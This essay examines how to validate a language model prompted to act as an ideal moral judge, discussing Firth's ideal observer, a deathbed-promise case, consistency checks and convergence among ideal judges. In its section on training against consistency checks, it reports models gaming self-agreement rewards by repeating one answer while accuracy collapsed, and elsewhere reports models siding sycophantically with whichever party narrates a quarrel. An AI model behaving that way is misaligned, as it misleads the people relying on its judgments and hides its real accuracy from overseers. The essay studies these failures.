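# How to validate a simulated ideal moral judge when there is no answer key

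## What an idealized moral rater is and what has to be checked

An idealized moral rater (idealized rater for short) is a language model instructed to judge a moral question as a person with certain ideal qualities would, such as knowing all the facts and having nothing to gain from the answer. Developers can then train another model to match its verdicts, which are called moral labels when used this way. In arithmetic, developers can check labels against an answer key, an independent record of the correct answers. Nobody has such a key for morality, so anyone relying on an idealized rater needs another reason to think its verdicts are good.

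Researchers simulate an ideal moral judge because real judges have well-known faults. Moral judgments are commonly collected from crowd workers, who may be in a hurry, know little about the matter or favour people like themselves. Even conscientious people make biased judgments. *The Artificial Moral Advisor* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) describes how racist intuitions distort the judgments of committed egalitarians, and how people overestimate the probability of outcomes they fear. Plague outbreaks in Zaire and India in the 1990s led to military quarantines, but HIV, tuberculosis and malaria, which sicken and kill more people, did not. A model trained on human labels learns such faults along with the good sense, because the labels do not show which judgments are faulty.

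A better source of labels would be valuable. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) point out in *Beyond Verdicts*, a survey of research on the moral competence of language models, that judging an answer is generally easier than producing one, so developers can use a good judge to train a model to behave better than before. Training can also pass on a bad judge's errors. There is some evidence that labels from models can replace labels from people. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) had models label moral cases using an algorithm that looks for a mutually coherent set of labels. Fine-tuning on these labels worked as well as fine-tuning on human labels, or better. However, they did not simulate an ideal judge, and their benchmarks, such as ETHICS and Norm Bank, take their reference answers from people. Their result bears on how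 much human labeling a model needs to match human opinion, but leaves open whether a model can improve on that opinion.

Writers on AI safety considered an idealized standard long before language models could act as raters. In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligent system should pursue humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", which he described as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", among other improvements. According to *Positive Alignment* (2026), he proposed this because people's present wishes are probably confused, biased and ignorant. An idealized rater applies the same idea to single verdicts, which is a much smaller undertaking. On the larger project, *Positive Alignment* does not assume that human flourishing extrapolates to any coherent endpoint, and *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) finds the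 whole framing not very useful.

### Firth's ideal observer

The best-known description of an ideal moral judge comes from the philosopher Roderick Firth's *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952). Firth proposed that to call an act right or wrong is to say that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way under certain conditions. He gave six qualities that make an observer ideal.

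The observer is omniscient about non-ethical facts. In a quarrel over a will, for example, the observer knows what the dead person said, how much money each claimant has and what each would do with more. Moral facts are excluded because they would make the definition circular. The right act would be the one approved by somebody who already knows which act is right. Firth had a similar reason for requiring all the non-ethical facts and not just the morally relevant ones. Giubilini and Savulescu explain that picking out the relevant facts requires an account of morality, which is what Firth was trying to define.

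The observer is also omnipercipient, meaning it can picture all of these facts vividly and use them all at once. Someone can know that a hospital has forty patients on a waiting list without imagining what the wait is like for any of them. The observer is disinterested, meaning it has no personal stake in the outcome, and dispassionate, meaning no anger, jealousy or attachment to a particular person affects its reactions. It is consistent, so it reacts the same way to cases that are alike. It is otherwise normal, so its reactions are still recognizably human.

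Kawall (2013), in *Ideal Observer Theories*, describes the general method as choosing each quality to remove a flaw in ordinary people's reactions, such as false beliefs, missing information, inconsistency or bias in one's own favour. Firth took this method to its limit and conceded that any plausible description of his observer would be "a partial description of God". Ben-Moshe, in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, thinks this goes too far, because it becomes unclear how anyone could find out what such a being would approve of or why they should care. He prefers Adam Smith's impartial spectator, a well-informed and fair bystander whom people learn to imagine by judging others and being judged by them.

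### A deathbed promise, and a prompt

The following case helps show how a list like Firth's leads to a label. A man promises a dying friend that he will give the friend's savings to the friend's nephew. The nephew is rich and doesn't know about the promise, and nobody else heard it. After the friend dies, the man controls the money. Would it be wrong for him to secretly give it to a hospital, which would do far more good with it?

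Smart (1956) discusses a version of this case in *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism*, in which the friend, dying on a desert island, is promised that his fortune will go to a jockey club. Smart defends giving it to a hospital instead, because the hospital can do more good with it and breaking a secret promise does nothing to weaken people's general trust in promises. The remaining harms are slight damage to the promiser's own habit of keeping his word and the discomfort of having to lie about what he promised. W. D. Ross took the opposite view of a very similar case in 1939. *Consequentialism and Promises* (Liberman, 2020) reports his view that honest men do not think about such a promise in Smart's way, because they recognize a duty to keep promises that is separate from the duty to do good. In defense of Smart's side, Alastair Norcross suggests that people may see that a man of good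 character would find the promise hard to break, and mistake this for a sign that breaking it is wrong. The central disagreement is over whether a promise itself creates a reason to keep it, even when breaking it would disappoint nobody.

The case is useful here because all the non-moral facts are known. Smart and Ross agree about how rich the beneficiary is and how many people will find out, so more information would not resolve their disagreement.

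To put the case to an idealized rater, a developer first writes a specification, which lists the ideal qualities the rater should have and the procedures it should follow. Firth's list can be turned into a specification almost line by line. The prompt might tell the model to judge the secret gift from the standpoint of someone who knows every non-moral fact about it, vividly imagines how it affects everyone, stands to gain nothing, feels neither anger nor affection towards anyone involved, treats like cases alike and is otherwise an ordinary human being.

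The prompt also has to specify which question the model should answer. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) separates three that are easy to confuse: whether an act is morally acceptable, what people would do, and what the model would do. In his article, Smart says he would probably keep the promise in practice, but he distinguishes this from what he ought to do, which is to break it. A rater that predicted his behaviour would therefore give the opposite of his moral verdict.

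Finally, the developer needs an output that a training procedure can use. *Value Entanglement* (2026), a study of how models represent different kinds of value, asked for a rating from -10 ("very morally wrong") to 10 ("very morally virtuous") and told the model to return only a single score. If an idealized rater gives the secret gift a -4, that number becomes the moral label. The developer can't tell from it whether the rater objected to the broken promise, to the secrecy or to something it misread in the description.

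Giubilini and Savulescu proposed an artificial moral advisor that would be disinterested, dispassionate and consistent, like Firth's observer, but would take its moral principles from the user. Its advice has the form "if these are your principles, then you ought to do this". *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor* takes up the proposal with several language models working together. An advisor of this sort is comparatively easy to check, because its advice can be compared with the user's own principles. An idealized rater has to judge what is right without taking the user's principles as given, so it can't be checked this way.

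### Three ways to get a bad label

Suppose that the -4 is a mistake. There are three quite different places where the mistake could have come in.

The specification may describe the wrong judge. Firth wanted the ideal judge to be dispassionate, whereas Rankin (2010), in *A Substantive Revision to Firth's Ideal Observer Theory*, argues that the judge should be passionate, partly because passion supplies the motivation to act. In the deathbed case it is hard to say who is right. The man's affection for his friend may be a bias that keeps money from sick people, or it may help him see that he owes the dead man something. People who agree that the judge should have a certain quality may still disagree about what it requires. An impartial judge might be specified as one who gives equal weight to "all concerned", but Ben-Moshe notes that in a slaveholding society the phrase might cover only other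 slaveholders. A developer cannot settle these disagreements by choosing whichever specification yields the correct verdicts, since that would require the missing answer key.

The simulation may also be unfaithful, meaning that the specification is fine but the model does not judge as the specified judge would. Telling a model that it knows every fact does not give it any facts, and telling it to be impartial does not remove any partiality it picked up in training. Irrelevant details can also affect its judgments. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) documents that irrelevant material placed beside a moral question can shift models' verdicts. MINT's *Language Model Moral Competence*, an overview of recent studies, describes an experiment in which several models did worse than people once the experimenters hid the morally important features among unimportant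 ones.

Philosophers worried about a human version of this problem before language models existed. Linda Zagzebski doubts that anyone can imagine being omniscient, let alone how they would then respond. Kawall (2006), in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*, answers that people only need to predict the ideal observer's reactions, much as they can predict what a bat will do without being able to echolocate. Kawall thinks a decent person with adequate information will mostly predict these reactions correctly. Critics may ask how that person can know the predictions are right, and Kawall replies that people can know something without knowing that they know it. This seems a reasonable defence of ordinary moral knowledge, but it doesn't much help a developer, who, even if a rater does get things right, needs evidence of that before deciding to train on thousands of its verdicts.

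The remaining possibility is that the specification lists sensible qualities and the model judges just as a person with those qualities would, but the verdict is still wrong. Smart and Ross's disagreement over the deathbed question suggests how this could happen. Neither had money at stake or lacked any relevant information, and if the question has a correct answer, one of them got it wrong. Perhaps being informed, calm and impartial is not enough to see every moral truth.

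We can't tell from a wrong label alone which of these happened. Errors can also cancel and produce a right label. For example, if the specification undervalues promises and the model overvalues whatever sounds respectable, the rater might give a good answer about the savings and a bad one about the next case.

### Two readings of the ideal judge

Whether a sound process can end in a false verdict depends on how an ideal judge's approval relates to rightness. On the constitutive reading, being right consists in being what an ideal judge would approve. As Kawall states it, acts are right because the observer would favour them, so the observer does not detect a rightness that was already there. On the evidential reading, an act is right or wrong independently of anyone's reaction, and the ideal judge's verdict is only good evidence of which it is.

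On the constitutive reading, an act is right because the ideal judge would approve of it. If the specification correctly describes that judge and the model judges as that judge would, the verdict cannot be wrong. Validating the rater therefore means checking only that the specification is correct and the simulation is faithful. This is like checking a forecast of what an absent person would say, except that this person can never confirm it.

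On the evidential reading, a developer must show all that and also that judges with these qualities tend to find the truth. A small advantage of this reading is that the qualities are easier to defend, because good information and a calm mind plausibly help people notice what is true. Defenders of the constitutive reading cannot say this, because on their view there is no prior truth to notice, and the list of qualities can start to look arbitrary. Ben-Moshe treats this apparent arbitrariness as one of the main challenges for his own theory.

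Practical proposals also face this choice. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) describes coherent extrapolated volition as making what humanity would want the criterion of correctness, which is in effect a constitutive reading with humanity as the judge. The paper itself proposes a floor of fixed requirements, including honesty, that even an idealized wish may not override. A system should not deceive, for example, even if it concluded that idealized humanity would endorse some kindly deception. The floor makes sense as a precaution in case the idealized wish doesn't settle what is right or the system has misidentified that wish.

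A developer does not have to settle this dispute before starting. However, a developer who is unsure which reading is correct has reason to check for all three kinds of failure, because all three are possible under the evidential reading.

### Reliability and validity

Suppose a bathroom scale always reads two kilograms too high. A woman who weighs 70 kilograms steps on it ten times, and it reads 72 every time. The scale is perfectly reliable, meaning that it gives the same reading when nothing relevant has changed. But it is not valid, because its readings do not match what it is meant to measure. Weighing her again would not reveal the error, but weighing an object known to be exactly 70 kilograms would, because the known weight serves as an answer key.

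The same goes for moral raters. A rater is reliable to the degree that its verdict on the deathbed promise stays the same when the developer asks again or changes the nephew to a niece. It is valid to the degree that its verdicts match what is morally right. Reliability matters because a rater that calls the secret gift wrong on Monday and permissible on Tuesday has made a mistake on one of those days, but a reliable rater can still be invalid. MINT describes a study of everyday quarrels from the online forum Reddit in which GPT-4 and Claude each gave similar verdicts when asked again (0.85 and 0.89 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), while agreement between different models never rose above 0.34. These models are old, but whatever the models' age, two reliable raters that contradict each other about the same quarrel cannot both be right.

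The scale example understates the problem, because a moral rater's errors are unlikely to be uniform. A scale that is off by exactly two kilograms still orders people correctly by weight, and a rater that scored every act two points too harshly would still rank acts correctly, so a developer who trained only on rankings would lose nothing. But a rater that gives no weight to promises made to the dead will misjudge the case of the savings and may still be right about theft and cruelty. Its accuracy on the easy cases is therefore little evidence of its accuracy on the hard one.

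The usual way to validate a rater is to compare it with an accepted standard. Of the 69 studies that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed, 52 scored models against reference judgments from sources such as crowd workers and experts. Snoswell and colleagues object that reasonable people disagree on many moral questions, and there may be no single correct answer to score against. An idealized rater is also meant to improve on ordinary human judgment, so when it departs from the human labels, the departure might be an error or the intended improvement, and we cannot tell which from the comparison.

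That leaves indirect tests. A developer can vary the wording of a case and see whether the verdict stays the same, or compare raters built on different specifications. The developer can also argue with a rater to see whether it changes its verdict only in response to good arguments. Another test is to restrict a rater to the knowledge of an earlier period and compare its verdicts with moral judgments that were later vindicated. Finally, the developer can show the rater's verdicts to well-informed people and ask whether they endorse them.

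## Consistency checks and what they can rule out

At a minimum, an idealized rater should not contradict itself. Developers can test this without an answer key, because two answers can be incompatible even when nobody knows which is right. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) proposed this approach in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* for testing models whose individual answers people cannot check.

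One of their examples is a forecast for the 2026 football World Cup. Suppose a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the tournament and a 40% chance of getting past the group stage. A team has to get past the group stage to win, so at least one of these numbers is wrong. We can see this without knowing anything about the teams, but we can't tell which number to correct.

A consistency check is a rule about how the relationship between several questions constrains their correct answers. The tester asks the model a set of related questions and looks for answers that break the rule. Each violation means that the model got at least one question in the set wrong.

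Very strong systems sometimes fail such checks. Leela Chess Zero plays chess at a superhuman level, and in a position without pawns or castling, rotating the board doesn't change who is winning. Yet Fluri and colleagues found rare positions in which rotating or mirroring the board changed the engine's estimate of a player's winning chances by up to 69%. They also asked GPT-3.5 for bail decisions on 1,560 defendants. In 78 cases, it would keep the defendant in jail but would release them if their criminal record were worse.

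Moral philosophers have applied the same reasoning to people. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, discusses the finding that people are more willing to divert a runaway trolley from five workmen onto one when the question is worded as saving the five than when it is worded as killing the one. Anyone whose verdict depends on the wording is wrong under one of the two wordings, whichever verdict is correct. She adds that it matters how often this happens. In one experiment about a man who lies to sell a faulty car, 88% of participants thought it worse to lie to a friend than to a stranger if they read about the stranger first, and 66% did if they read about the friend first. She infers that the order decided the answer for about 22% of people, leaving 78% who would have answered the same either way.

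Experimenters usually show each wording to a different group of people, so they have to infer how many individuals would have changed their minds. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, showed the same people both wordings and concluded that this strengthened the evidence against some moral judgments. A developer can test a model this way more easily, by putting each wording in a separate conversation, so that the model has no memory of the other, and counting the contradictions directly.

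Training in philosophy does not seem to prevent order and wording effects. Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, found that 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy were as susceptible to these effects as 921 other academics, even after a forced pause to consider other ways of describing the case. An idealized rater is supposed to do better, because consistency is one of the qualities on Firth's list. If a rater built from that list contradicts itself, the model is not judging as the specification requires. This is true on both the constitutive and the evidential reading.

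### Two checks on the deathbed promise

Suppose a developer asks the rater whether the man should (A) give the savings to the nephew, as he promised, or (B) secretly give them to the hospital. The rater picks A. The developer then swaps the options, so that A is the hospital, and the rater picks A again. It has now endorsed both keeping the promise and breaking it. The order of the options doesn't affect what the man ought to do, so one of these answers is a mistake, unless the options are equally good and the rater had to pick one anyway. The developer can allow for this by letting the rater answer that the options are equally good. Repeating the same question several times also helps, because a model's answers vary somewhat by chance.

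Another check uses the rating scale. The rater gave the secret gift a -4. The developer then changes one fact, so that the nephew is now poor and badly needs the money. This should not make the secret gift any better. Smart would agree because diverting the money now does less good overall, and Ross would agree because the nephew's poverty does not weaken the promise. If the score rises to -1, at least one of the scores is wrong. The check is useful because people who disagree about the verdict can still agree that this change should not raise the score.

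For the same reason, it can't settle their disagreement. A rater would pass both checks whether it always sided with Smart or always sided with Ross.

Passing a consistency check doesn't show that a rater is accurate. Suppose a rater gives yes-or-no verdicts on many pairs of cases, and the two cases in each pair have the same correct answer. If its verdicts on a pair differ, exactly one of them is wrong. If they agree, either both are right or both are wrong, and the check can't distinguish these possibilities. So if the verdicts differ in a share f of the pairs, the rater's error rate is between f/2 and 1 − f/2. A rater that contradicts itself on 10% of pairs could be wrong anywhere from 5% to 95% of the time. For one that never contradicts itself, the range is 0% to 100%.

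Testing for more kinds of consistency doesn't remove this problem. Seror (2025), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, asked 39 models five moral questions in 161 rounds, restricting the available answers differently each time. Seror then tested whether each model's choices could all have come from one stable set of preferences. Seven models passed, meaning their choices were more consistent than 95% of randomly generated sets of choices. One of them was Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model that few people would choose as a moral adviser. The test checks only whether some set of preferences could explain the choices, so a model with consistently cruel preferences would also pass.

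### How often models contradict themselves

van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, ran consistency checks on 2,939 everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a quarrel. They had one model rewrite each dilemma in eleven ways and asked four others, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, who was at fault. This produced 129,156 judgments. Small surface edits, such as adding a sentence about the weather, changed 7.5% of verdicts. That is about what we would expect from chance, since the models also varied on between 4% and 13% of dilemmas when asked the unchanged question again.

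Changing the point of view had a much larger effect, altering 24.3% of verdicts. Some rewrites put the story in the third person, so "I dated my ex" became "The main person dated their partner". In others, the narrator still said "I" but no longer used the forum's slang. For 37.9% of all dilemmas, the verdict stayed the same under surface edits but changed under a new point of view. A developer who tested only surface edits would have thought these verdicts were stable.

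Most of the instability was in the hard cases. When a model had originally found nobody at fault, its verdict changed in 54% of the rewrites, compared with 8.9% when it had blamed the other person. An average over all cases can therefore look reassuring even when the rater is inconsistent on the questions where a developer most wants its help.

The format of the prompt mattered about as much as the point of view. On unedited dilemmas, asking for the explanation before the verdict instead of after it changed 22.8% of verdicts, and moving the instructions to a separate system message changed 22.5%. Anyone collecting moral labels has to choose a format, usually without much thought, and these figures suggest that a different choice would noticeably change the labels.

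Newer models seem more consistent, at least when cases are reworded. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) found that GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and three other models each gave matching verdicts on at least nine of ten pairs of paraphrased cases. But ten pairs are too few to distinguish a 10% failure rate from a 1% rate, and Madur did not test changes in point of view.

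Larger models also seem harder to distract. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* found that an unpleasant but unrelated story, such as one about a foul smell, made Llama 3.2 3B over 30% less likely on average to choose the decent option in easy cases. Such stories had no significant effect on GPT-4.1's judgments of other people's everyday actions.

### Who decides what is irrelevant

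A changed verdict is only an error if the change in the question should have made no difference. It clearly shouldn't when only the weather changes, but this is less clear when the point of view changes. Two reviewers checked a sample of 100 of van Nuenen and Sachdeva's rewrites and agreed that every one preserved the central conflict. But the researchers acknowledge that a new point of view can subtly alter who seems to be acting and how prominent their intentions are, and both can matter morally. They also adapted the prompt to each format, which may account for some of the changed verdicts. So the 24.3% probably includes some reasonable responses to slightly different stories, and we don't know how many.

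The problem is sharper in a variant of the deathbed case where a nurse overhears the promise. In the original, nobody else heard it. On Smart's view the nurse matters, because a broken promise that other people know about weakens their trust in promises. Ross holds that the man had a duty to keep his word regardless of who was listening. If the developer treats the nurse as an irrelevant detail, they have unintentionally taken Ross's side, and a rater that follows Smart's reasoning consistently will fail the check.

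A verdict can also justifiably change when a person's identity is swapped. Madur's test varies people's race and religion, which should rarely affect a moral verdict, but it also varies their age and criminal history, which sometimes should. For example, an employer choosing someone to guard a safe may reasonably consider a conviction for theft.

A consistency check needs no answer key, but it does rest on moral judgments about which changes to a case are relevant. These judgments are often easier to make than the verdicts being tested, and there is some evidence that people's views about relevance are fairly steady. Dabbagh's *Intuitions about moral relevance* discusses a study in which framing did not affect these views. However, many participants rejected claims about relevance that some philosophers consider self-evident. A developer would do well to start with changes that all sides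 agree are irrelevant, and to treat the relevance of other changes as an open question.

Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, base their measure on this idea. They define moral sensitivity as the ability to pick out the morally relevant features of a situation, and test for it by checking whether a model lists the same features after they add irrelevant material. They wrote 1,000 short cases with the help of models and added emotional stories, stray details or unrelated chat histories. Two experts checked 30 cases with added details and almost entirely agreed that the additions were irrelevant.

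Each model's lists were then converted into vectors, which are strings of numbers that represent meaning, and scored by how closely the vectors pointed in the same direction, with 1 meaning the same direction. Across eight recent models, the average similarity between the lists for the clean and the cluttered cases was between 0.80 and 0.86. Lists for unrelated cases scored between 0.57 and 0.69, which served as the threshold. A much weaker model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, fell to around the threshold in several conditions, so the measure can detect at least gross failures.

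This is more encouraging than the earlier results, but the threshold is low. If a stray detail made a model drop the promise from its list of what matters in the deathbed case, but the model still mentioned the secrecy, the patients and the nephew, the shortened list would probably still resemble the original far more than it would resemble a list about, say, a dispute at work. The researchers found that added material often changed how many features the models listed. They think this mostly reflects how finely a model divides up the same content, but admit that their measure may be too coarse to show real moral changes. They also point out that a model giving the same generic answer to every case would score perfectly. For example, a model could answer "Consider honesty, fairness and possible harm" to the deathbed case and to almost any other.

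### More consistent, but no better at judging

If consistency and good judgment usually improved together, a developer could still use consistency as a rough guide to judgment. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) describes a case in which they did not improve together. The three researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, tested whether a model that learns to argue well about moral dilemmas also learns to judge them well. They trained Gemma-4 4B, a small model, on 156 dilemmas drawn from *Les Misérables*, *Pride and Prejudice*, *Moby-Dick* and *Crime and Punishment*. Each dilemma sets two duties against each other, and a logic program confirmed that, as formally stated, no action could fulfil both.

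The training used a tournament of arguments. For each dilemma, the model wrote eight arguments from an assigned ethical theory, such as utilitarianism. The same model then judged all 28 pairs on their logic, rhetoric and handling of opposing views. It compared each pair in both orders, and the researchers counted a tie if its preference changed with the order.

From these results they estimated a strength s for every argument, assuming that argument 1 beats argument 2 with probability exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + ν·exp(s₂)), where ν > 1 allows for ties. They subtracted a length penalty from each strength to get a score, then compared each argument's score with the average of the other seven. Training made arguments that scored above this average more likely and the rest less likely. The reward did not depend on whether the model's moral verdicts were right or consistent.

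The researchers then tested the model on three sets of questions it had not trained on. In MoralChoice, the model chooses between two actions, with the options in either order. ELEPHANT contains posts from people seeking advice and measures, among other things, "moral sycophancy", which here means siding with whichever party to the conflict tells the story. In MORABLES, the model picks which of five morals fits a fable.

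| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Choice changes with the order of the options (ambiguous dilemmas) | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Advice is indirect or hedged | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Model sides with the narrator from both sides (moral sycophancy) | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Model accepts the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Model picks the correct moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became more than twice as consistent under reordering and much more direct. Its arguments used "must" and "should" more often and "because" less often. But it agreed with both sides of a quarrel about as often as before, accepted the user's description of the problem slightly more often and did a little worse on the fables. By the earlier arithmetic, the improved consistency under reordering lowers the minimum error rate on the ambiguous dilemmas from about 7% to about 3%, if these dilemmas have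 correct answers at all, but it doesn't show how far the actual error rate is above that minimum.

Agreeing with both parties to the same quarrel is itself a contradiction, so the results partly show that the model improved on one kind of consistency and not on another. The fables are the only test here with an answer key, and finding the moral of a story may depend as much on reading comprehension as on moral judgment. The rate of accepting the user's framing depends heavily on which model measures it. For the small model's original replies, the rate was 5.2% when the small model graded them and 54.3% when the larger Gemma-4 31B did, although it rose after training by both measures.

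The researchers also had the model compare arguments written by people. Its preference changed with the order of the arguments in 29.9% of comparisons before training and 38.5% after, even though the same training had made it more consistent at answering dilemmas. This matters especially for idealized raters, since they are judges. A developer can't assume that consistency measured in one task will carry over to another.

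Results from a 4B model can show that consistency under reordering may improve without better performance on the other measures, because one clear example is enough to refute the claim that the two always go together. The same pattern appeared in two variations of the training, one of which used invented dilemmas instead of literary ones. But the researchers ran each version only once, on a single small model, so the study can't establish how common the pattern is or whether it would hold for a frontier model. Size alone may not close the gap between consistency and performance on other measures. When comparing arguments written by people, Gemma-4 31B failed to settle on a winner in only 10.7% of pairs, against 33.5% for the small model, yet the winners it chose matched people's preferences only slightly more often (80.4% against 78.5%). The larger model probably settled some harder pairs,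 so the small difference in agreement is weaker evidence against it than it first appears.

### When the check becomes a training target

Consistency can be some evidence of accuracy. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) finds that performance on some consistency checks correlates strongly with accuracy across forecasting models. A plausible explanation is that more capable models are both more consistent and more accurate. Researchers can measure this correlation because the forecasted events eventually happen and provide an answer key. Without one, nobody can measure it in the same way for moral raters. Even if the correlation exists for them, it may disappear once developers start training on the check.

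Training a model to be consistent can make it less accurate, as has happened on problems whose answers are known. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) describes training a model by having it answer each problem several times and rewarding answers that match its most common one. At first this reward tracked correctness well. With longer training, the model's agreement with itself rose suddenly while its accuracy on test problems collapsed, because it could earn the reward by giving the same answer every time, right or wrong.

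*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) found that other rewards based on a model's own confidence or agreement also all eventually fail, though in different ways, however carefully researchers tune the training. Rewarding a model for the probability it assigns to its whole answer produces very short answers, since every extra word lowers that probability. Rewarding it for low uncertainty about each word can produce repetition. Collapse may not be universal, since in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026), models that were confident at the start never collapsed, even with much longer training. But a model can be confidently wrong from the start, so this result offers little reassurance about a moral rater.

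The researchers noticed the collapse in these experiments because they could compare the model's answers with the correct ones. A developer who trained a moral rater to agree with itself would see the consistency score rise but, without correct answers, couldn't measure whether accuracy was falling.

One precaution is to keep some checks out of training, choosing ones that differ in kind from those used in it. When Fluri and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to consider each forecasting question together with its opposite, serious contradictions between a question and its opposite fell from 10.9% of cases to 2.9%, but those between paraphrases rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. So retelling the deathbed promise from the nephew's side might still expose errors in a rater trained to ignore the order of options. It also helps to search for failures deliberately instead of sampling cases at random. In chess,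 an algorithm that kept modifying positions to make the engine contradict itself found up to nine times as many serious failures as random search.

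## Whether differently specified ideal judges would agree

A consistency check compares a rater's verdicts with each other, so it can't show whether the specification describes the right judge. A developer who worries about this can write several specifications and see whether they lead to the same verdict.

Suppose the developer writes three descriptions of an ideal judge. The first describes Adam Smith's impartial spectator, who imagines what everyone involved feels. The second describes a person who has thought about the question for years, studied the best arguments on every side and reached a stable view. The third describes a panel of informed people, none with power over the others, who must reach a decision they can justify to one another. Each description has critics, but if all three judges would call the secret gift to the hospital wrong, someone who objects only to the impartial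 spectator has little reason to reject the label, because the other two judges support it. If the judges would disagree, the label depends on which description the developer chose.

Long before anyone could simulate an ideal judge, philosophers were arguing about whether differently specified ones would agree. Separately, a model that plays all three judges might give matching answers just because it is the same model each time.

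### The intersection of independent lies

The biologist Richard Levins recommended a similar test in 1966. Mathematical models of evolution leave a lot out, and it is often hard to tell whether a prediction comes from real biology or from the simplifications. Levins advised biologists to build several models that simplify in different ways and to trust what the models have in common. Philosophers of science call this method robustness analysis. In his main example, different models all predicted that species in uncertain environments would evolve to tolerate a wide range of conditions.

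Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that agreement between models guarantees a true prediction only if at least one of the models is true. If they might all be false, they may agree only because they share a false assumption.

This mistake would be easy to make with the deathbed promise. Suppose the developer tells each judge to consider "everyone affected", meaning everyone still alive. The dead friend then has no claim in any of the three specifications, and the nephew doesn't know what he is missing. All three judges may well favour the hospital only because the developer left out the man who received the promise. A sensible precaution is to list the assumptions that all the specifications share and write another specification without the most doubtful one.

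### Reasons to expect agreement

Firth expected ideal observers to agree because he had tried to remove the things that make ordinary people disagree. His theory also depends on their agreement, since he defined a right act by how *any* ideal observer would react. If some approved of the secret gift and others disapproved, it would be neither right nor wrong.

The philosopher Michael Smith argued in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that what people have reason to do depends on what they would want if they were fully rational, and that all fully rational people would want the same things. He counted people as fully rational, roughly, if they have no false beliefs, know everything relevant, reason correctly and have desires that fit together. These conditions don't include any moral conclusions, so it would be a discovery if everyone who met them agreed about morality.

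In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Michael Smith (2024) explains that the convergence he claimed thirty years earlier was among all possible rational beings, not just the people who happen to exist. If everyone alive wanted only pleasure, their agreement would be an accident, because other people might have wanted something else just as coherently. His evidence for convergence was partly historical. Sobel (1999) reports in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?* that Smith thought moral argument tends to bring people into agreement and had helped to end some disputes that once looked hopeless.

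Derek Parfit hoped for something similar. In 1984 he wrote that non-religious ethics was at too early a stage for anyone to predict whether people would come to agree about it, as they do about mathematics. In *On What Matters* (2011) he tried to show that three rival theories already agree more than their defenders think. These were Kant's ethics, contractualism (an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject) and rule consequentialism (people should follow the rules whose general acceptance would have the best results). He compared the theories' defenders to climbers going up the same mountain from different sides.

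Such agreement would be good news for a developer whose specifications came from these traditions. But Parfit had to revise the theories to make them agree, and the version of consequentialism he included judges acts by rules. Smart judged each act by its own results, which is why he defended breaking the promise. The theories Parfit included could therefore all agree while Smart still disagreed with them.

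### Reasons to doubt it

Richard Brandt replied to Firth in 1955 that ideal observers might not all react alike, because people who are informed, calm and impartial can still care about different things if they grew up differently. He had seen a possible case during his fieldwork with the Hopi of Arizona. Children there tied birds to strings and played with them so roughly that the birds seldom lived long, and adults did not object. Brandt looked for a factual belief that would explain this, such as a belief that birds feel no pain, and found none. If there was no such belief, giving everyone the same facts would not have ended the disagreement. Brandt may have missed one, though, because an outsider can easily overlook a belief that nobody thinks to mention.

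Sobel makes a related objection to Michael Smith's historical evidence. People have often come to agree because an argument relied on false beliefs or religious authority, because the speaker was charismatic, or because those who disagreed were in no position to say so. Many of them also already shared a culture and a moral vocabulary, so argument may only have shown them that they agreed. Evidence for Smith's view would have to come from very different cultures that reached agreement through facts and good reasoning, and Sobel finds that Smith has not supplied it.

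Sobel also asks how specific the agreement has to be. Perhaps all rational people want to live a good life, but this tells us very little. Similarly, three ideal judges might agree that the man should "honour his friend and consider those in need" and still disagree about who gets the money. A developer needs them to agree on something specific enough to serve as a label.

Requiring every rational being to agree makes the theory fragile, since a single exception would refute it. *The Intellectually Modest Criminal* discusses Gilbert Harman's example of a successful criminal who sees no reason not to harm people outside his organization. If this man could be fully rational, on Michael Smith's account we should doubt that there are any moral facts. Sobel finds it hard to take seriously the idea that nobody would have a reason even to avoid pain unless all rational beings converged. In *Michael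 Smith and the Daleks*, Lenman denies that taking morality seriously requires expecting every rational agent to accept it. If Lenman is right, a lack of convergence need not undermine ordinary morality, but it would still be a problem for a test that relies on convergence.

Smith now thinks that his 1994 argument failed. He imagines two excellent philosophers called Shinger and Shcanlon (after Peter Singer, a utilitarian, and T. M. Scanlon, a contractualist). Each studies the other's premises carefully, finds what seem to be good grounds for rejecting them and ends up with a coherent view. To tell whether one of them has reasoned badly, we would need to know which premises deserve belief. But Smith wanted to use the agreement of ideal reasoners to establish what is desirable, so he could not assume what is desirable in order to identify the ideal reasoners. He had once suggested that bad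 reasoners would be guilty of groupthink or intellectual arrogance, but he concedes that he never managed to define these faults without assuming the conclusions that good reasoners would reach.

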